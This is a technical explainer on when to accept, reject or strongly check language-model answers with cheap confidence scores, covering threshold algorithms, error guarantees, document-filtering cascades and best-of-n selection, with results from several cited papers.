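Suppose half the answers are right and both penalties are 5. For an answer with score w, the loss is then 10 × (1 − w) for accepting, 10 × w for rejecting and 1 for checking. At a score of 0.05, rejecting has the smallest loss, 0.5. At 0.3, rejecting has a loss of 3 and accepting has a loss of 7, so checking is best. The policy rejects below 0.1, accepts above 0.9 and checks everything in between.

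With both penalties at 1, accepting or rejecting never incurs a larger penalty than checking, so the policy makes no checks. If the penalties stay at 5 but 90% of answers are right, the thresholds move to 0.18 and 0.98. Wrong answers are rarer in this case, so accepting one adds more to the false acceptance rate.

### Calibration and sharpness

A calibrated scorer can still be useless. If half the answers are right and the scorer gives every answer 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but every answer needs a strong check, so the average loss in the example above is 1 per answer. A calibrated scorer whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 reduces the loss only to 0.90. One that gives half the answers 0.02 and the other half 0.98 reduces it to 0.20 and needs no strong checks. Kiyani and colleagues use the term sharpness for scores that are often close to 0 or 1.

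Sharpness is the average distance of a score from 0.5, and it can be at most 0.5. On competition problems from the MATH benchmark, it was 0.467 at level 2 and 0.358 at level 5, the hardest level.

Sharp scores are not necessarily accurate probabilities. On level 2, the scorer's mean squared error was 0.089. Giving every answer a score of 0.922, the fraction of answers that were right, would have lowered the error to 0.072. The scorer still ranked answers well, with a right answer outscoring a wrong one 88% of the time. An algorithm that learns its thresholds from strong checks can use such scores despite their poor calibration.

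### Why some confident decisions need a check

Selective Strong Verification learns its thresholds as it goes:

1. The cheap scorer scores the next answer.
2. If the score is between the two thresholds, a strong check decides.
3. If the score is above the accept threshold, the algorithm accepts the answer. With a small probability q, it runs a strong check instead and follows the verdict.
4. If the score is below the reject threshold, the algorithm rejects the answer, with the same kind of random exception.
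5. After each strong check, the algorithm adjusts its thresholds.

When a checked answer is wrong, the accept threshold rises by η × (1 − α)/q if the answer scored above it, and falls by η × α/q if not. Here α is the target false acceptance rate, η is a step size, and q is the probability of checking the answer, which is 1 if its score is between the thresholds. A mirror-image rule moves the reject threshold when a checked answer is right.

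With a target of 15%, each wrong answer that scores above the threshold raises it by 0.85 units, and each one that scores below lowers it by 0.15. These changes cancel when 15 of every 100 wrong answers score above the threshold, because 15 × 0.85 = 85 × 0.15.

Without random checks, the algorithm would check only answers scored between the two thresholds. It would never find a wrong answer above the accept threshold or a right answer below the reject threshold, so the accept threshold could only fall and the reject threshold could only rise. As the zone between them shrank, the algorithm would check fewer and fewer answers. As with a shortlist, the log would not show the errors.

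Dividing by q corrects for checking only a fraction of the confident decisions. If the algorithm checks one in ten, it finds only a tenth of the wrong answers above the accept threshold, so each one it finds has to count ten times. Suppose all the other wrong answers fall between the thresholds, where the algorithm checks every answer. Without the division, the accept threshold would settle where about 64% of wrong answers score above it, instead of 15%.

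### Rarer checks weaken the guarantee

Kiyani and colleagues prove their limits without assuming anything about the questions, the language model or the cheap scorer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false acceptance rate is at most the target plus a margin of

1/(ηN) + 2/(qN) + √(2 × log(4/δ) / (qN)) + log(4/δ) / (3qN)

where N is the number of wrong answers in the stream so far and q is the lowest checking probability. For false rejections, N is the number of right answers. This table gives the margin in percentage points for δ = 0.05 and η = 0.05:

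| Wrong answers in the stream | 1 in 10 confident decisions checked | 1 in 100 checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 35 | No useful limit |
| 10,000 | 10 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 10 |

The square-root term dominates and depends on q × N, so checking a tenth as often requires about ten times as many wrong answers to reach the same margin.

In the paper's experiments, the error rates ended much closer to the targets than the proof guarantees. On MATH, with targets of 5% and 20%, every final rate was within one percentage point of its target. But the step sizes and starting thresholds differed between targets and difficulty levels, and a developer with a new stream would not know good values in advance.

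The algorithm did much worse when Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) ran it as a baseline for their own method in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*. The scorers were language models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The target false acceptance rate was 20%, but the actual rate on MATH was 77% with the smaller scorer and 58% with the larger one, and both scorers missed the target on all four datasets. The streams had at most 3,000 answers, so the thresholds had little time to adjust. The scorers also gave wrong MATH answers an average score of about 0.83.

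Hajihashemi and Shen's method chooses between the two scorers and uses the share of other answers to the same problem that agree with the candidate. It met both error targets on every dataset. They may have tuned the baseline less carefully than their own method, but their results show that the guarantee can allow very large errors on short streams.

### Sudoku and hard mathematics

In the Sudoku experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4×4 puzzles one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each digit, and the strong check was a program that compared the digit with the known solution. The last column of this table gives the estimated result of a simpler policy, which checks every digit in a random share of the puzzles and none in the rest.

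| Target for both error rates | Strong checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Same number of checks, random puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No strong checks | 0 | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 36.2% | 35.1% |
| 10% | 1.24 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| 5% | 2.06 | 42.1% | 37.7% |
| 1% | 2.87 | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| Every digit checked | 5.32 | 44.2% | 44.2% |

With a target of 1%, the algorithm achieved about 90% of the possible improvement with 54% of the checks. GPT-4o-mini solved fewer than half of the puzzles even when every digit was checked, because a check can reject a wrong digit but the model still has to propose the right one.

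The result was weaker on the hardest MATH problems. The algorithm solved 60% of them with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every answer until one passed solved 63.5% with 2.8. About 48% of individual answers to these problems were right, so checking fully on a random 71% of the problems and returning one unchecked answer to each of the others would solve about 59%, also with 2 checks per problem. The thresholds therefore added little, which fits the scorer's lower sharpness on these problems.

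### Setting a threshold from a few labels

Document filtering applies the same question to every document in a collection, such as whether a contract contains a certain clause, so a system can set its threshold once, from a sample. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) presents BARGAIN, a method for deciding when a small language model can answer in place of a large one. The user might ask for 90% agreement with the large model and allow a 10% chance of missing that target.

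1. The small model answers the question for every document and gives a confidence score.
2. BARGAIN starts with a strict threshold that covers only the most confident 5% or so of the answers.
3. It draws random documents above the threshold and has the large model label them, until a statistical test shows that the two models agree often enough.
4. It lowers the threshold to take in another 5% of the documents and repeats the test.
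5. When a threshold looks unlikely to pass, BARGAIN returns to the last one that did. It keeps the small model's answers above that threshold and sends the remaining documents to the large model.

The test works like a series of bets that the models agree more than 90% of the time. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each label by

1 + b × (x − 0.9)

where x is 1 if the models agree and 0 if they don't, and b is the size of the bet. If the true agreement is 90% or less, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. A threshold passes when the stake reaches 10. With b = 1, this takes 25 agreements in a row. An older test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the results vary, would need 116. BARGAIN adjusts the size of its bets to the labels it has already seen.

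Testing 20 thresholds would normally require a stricter test for each, because every test is another chance of a false pass. BARGAIN avoids the stricter tests by stopping at the first failure. It can return a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

A version of BARGAIN with separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" avoided 37% of the GPT-4o calls on average across four collections, with GPT-4o-mini as the small model and GPT-4o as the large one. SUPG, an earlier method whose guarantee holds only for very large samples, avoided 8%. The saving depended heavily on the task. BARGAIN avoided only 11% of the calls when the question was whether a film's characters make decisions based on false information.

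False rejections are harder to limit. BARGAIN can also aim for a given recall, but guaranteeing it lowers precision when relevant documents are rare. Zeighami and colleagues prove that any method that samples high-scoring documents more often, and guarantees the recall target on every possible collection, must then return mostly irrelevant documents. This is because a few relevant documents may have very low scores, and a random sample can easily miss them. If 10 of 10,000 low-scoring documents are relevant, a random sample of 300 contains none of them 74% of the time.

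BARGAIN therefore offers a weaker guarantee, which leaves out score ranges where fewer than about 2% of the documents are relevant. On a collection of images in which one in 1,000 was relevant, this raised precision from 0.1% to 97.8% while still meeting the recall target. But the guarantee does not cover the false rejection that matters most in best-of-n, in which the filter ranks an excellent candidate among thousands of poor ones.

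### Possible and achieved savings

A filter may call the large model often because its cheap scorer is poor or because its thresholds are too cautious. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*. They had a large model label all 254,369 documents in ten collections, so they could work out the best thresholds afterwards. Cascadeability is the largest share of documents the cheap scorer could have decided with those thresholds while still meeting the target for overall agreement with the large model. The realization gap is the difference between that share and the share the cheap scorer actually decided.

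They compared four systems with a target of 95% agreement. These are the results for one family of models:

| System | Cheap scorer | Large-model calls avoided | Average agreement | Runs that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOTUS | Small language model | 83.3% | 97.1% | 982 of 1,000 |
| BARGAIN | Same small model | 49.4% | 98.6% | 988 of 1,000 |
| ScaleDoc | Small network trained for each question | 50.7% | 96.0% | 850 of 1,000 |
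| Task Cascade | Series of simpler questions | 79.1% | 95.5% | 8 of 10 |

LOTUS and BARGAIN had almost the same potential, with cascadeability within two percentage points on every collection, but BARGAIN realised much less of it. BARGAIN's stronger guarantee was useful on some difficult collections, such as a set of 489 legal contracts, where LOTUS missed the target in 13 of 100 runs and BARGAIN never did. But BARGAIN avoided only 11% of the calls there, compared with 82% for LOTUS.

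The sample size probably explains part of that gap. Hou and colleagues reserved 10% of each collection for setting thresholds, which came to about 49 documents for the contracts. Showing 95% agreement with a 5% chance of error takes about 59 agreements in a row in a large collection and somewhat fewer in a small one. With only 49, even a perfect small model could not have passed the test for all the contracts.

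BARGAIN is also stricter than the target requires. It requires 95% agreement among the documents that the small model decides, even though the large model's answers count as correct. If the small model decides half of the documents, 90% agreement among those would be enough to reach 95% overall. The study also tied BARGAIN's two thresholds together, so that accepting above 0.9 meant rejecting below 0.1. When one end of the scale is more reliable than the other, separate thresholds could let the small model decide more documents.

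Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, also find existing thresholds too cautious. They object that methods like BARGAIN add a safety margin at every score, even where the sample contains plenty of labels. Their method adds one only where labels are scarce. Together with a better cheap scorer, this made filtering 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the best earlier method on each of three collections. The method met a 90% target on 95% of the questions. They estimate that filtering could be sped up by a further 4 to 20 times, but this assumes the large model's stated confidence is accurate.

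Avoiding a given share of the large model's calls saves a smaller share of the cost. In Hou and colleagues' main comparison, the small model cost 28% as much per input token as the large one and had to read every document. By the formula for the scoring bill, avoiding 83% of the large model's calls therefore saves only about 56% of the cost, not counting the cost of setting thresholds. Designing the simpler questions for Task Cascade cost so much that the method's total cost was 2.9 to 12.3 times that of having the large model read everything.

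### Averages over different kinds of question

Selective Strong Verification uses only the cheap score, so its error limits apply to the whole stream and not to each kind of question, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a stream contains 900 wrong answers in algebra and 100 in geometry. If the algorithm accepts 10% of the wrong algebra answers and 60% of the wrong geometry answers, its overall false acceptance rate is 15%, so it would meet a 15% target while accepting most of the wrong geometry answers.

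A separate threshold for each subject would fix this, but each subject would then need enough wrong answers of its own. With ten subjects of equal size, the margin in each subject's guarantee would be about three times as wide.

A filter can also meet an overall accuracy target while wrongly rejecting many relevant documents. If 10% of documents are relevant, a filter that misses half of them can still match the large model's decisions on 95% of all documents. Hou and colleagues found the largest differences between systems when relevant documents were rare, although the systems' overall accuracy looked similar.

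### Guarantees against people instead of a model

All of these guarantees measure errors against the strong check. This mattered little in the Sudoku and MATH experiments, because both strong checks used the correct answer. A deployed system usually doesn't have the correct answer. Kim and colleagues write that researchers in document filtering conventionally treat the large model's answers as the truth.

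Those answers can be far from the truth. Hou and colleagues used two large models to label which contracts contain a promise not to sue over or challenge intellectual property. One model labeled 19% of the contracts as containing it, and the other labeled 47%. They must have disagreed on at least 28% of the contracts, so at least one of them was wrong on 14% or more. If that model is the strong check, a filter that agrees with it on 95% of contracts may be right on only 81%.

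Setting the thresholds with human labels avoids this problem. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for LLM judges that compare two answers. If a judge's confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. The paper sets the thresholds on 500 human-labelled comparisons, so its guarantee is about agreement with people.

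On summaries of Reddit posts, the system reached its target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, but it judged only 56% of the pairs. GPT-4 never reached the target when it had to judge every pair. The system's guarantee also assumes that new comparisons resemble the labelled ones, an assumption that Selective Strong Verification does not need.

### Finding the best answer in a pool

Accepting or rejecting single answers is a different task from finding the best answer in a pool. A yes-or-no check is enough when any correct answer will do, as in Sudoku, but it can't separate a good essay from an excellent one. Even a filter with a low false rejection rate can reject the best answer. If 20 answers in a pool of 100 are acceptable, a filter with a 5% false rejection rate rejects one of them on average, and that one could be the best answer in every pool.

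A check can also be less useful when the system needs only one correct answer. Suppose five answers have calibrated scores of 0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and they succeed independently. A rule that accepts above 0.9 and rejects below 0.1 would check the last four. But the system can already return the first. Checking one of the others, and switching to it if it passes, raises the chance of success only from 95% to 97.5%.

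*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds a selection method on this idea. The method runs a check only if the result could change which candidate wins. It can also check a single claim that several candidates support or contradict, which helps if the leading candidates differ on it. In tests on questions about medical images, with 16 answers per question, the method improved selection when the checks were reliable and distinguished between the leading answers, but it did not help everywhere.

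Random checks can still be useful for a shortlist. With 100 candidates and a shortlist of ten, the system could send one random discarded answer per request to the reference scorer, raising the scoring compute from 11 units to 12. Each discarded answer has a 1 in 90 chance of being checked, so each result gets a weight of 90. If 1% of the checks find an answer that beats the shortlist's winner, the filter discards about 0.9 such answers per pool on average. The system can also return the better answer whenever a check finds one.

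For about the same compute as fully scoring a random 1% of requests, single checks cover many more prompts, so they are more likely to reveal a kind of prompt on which the filter does badly. But unlike full scoring, they cannot show how often the filter discards the candidate the reward model would score highest.
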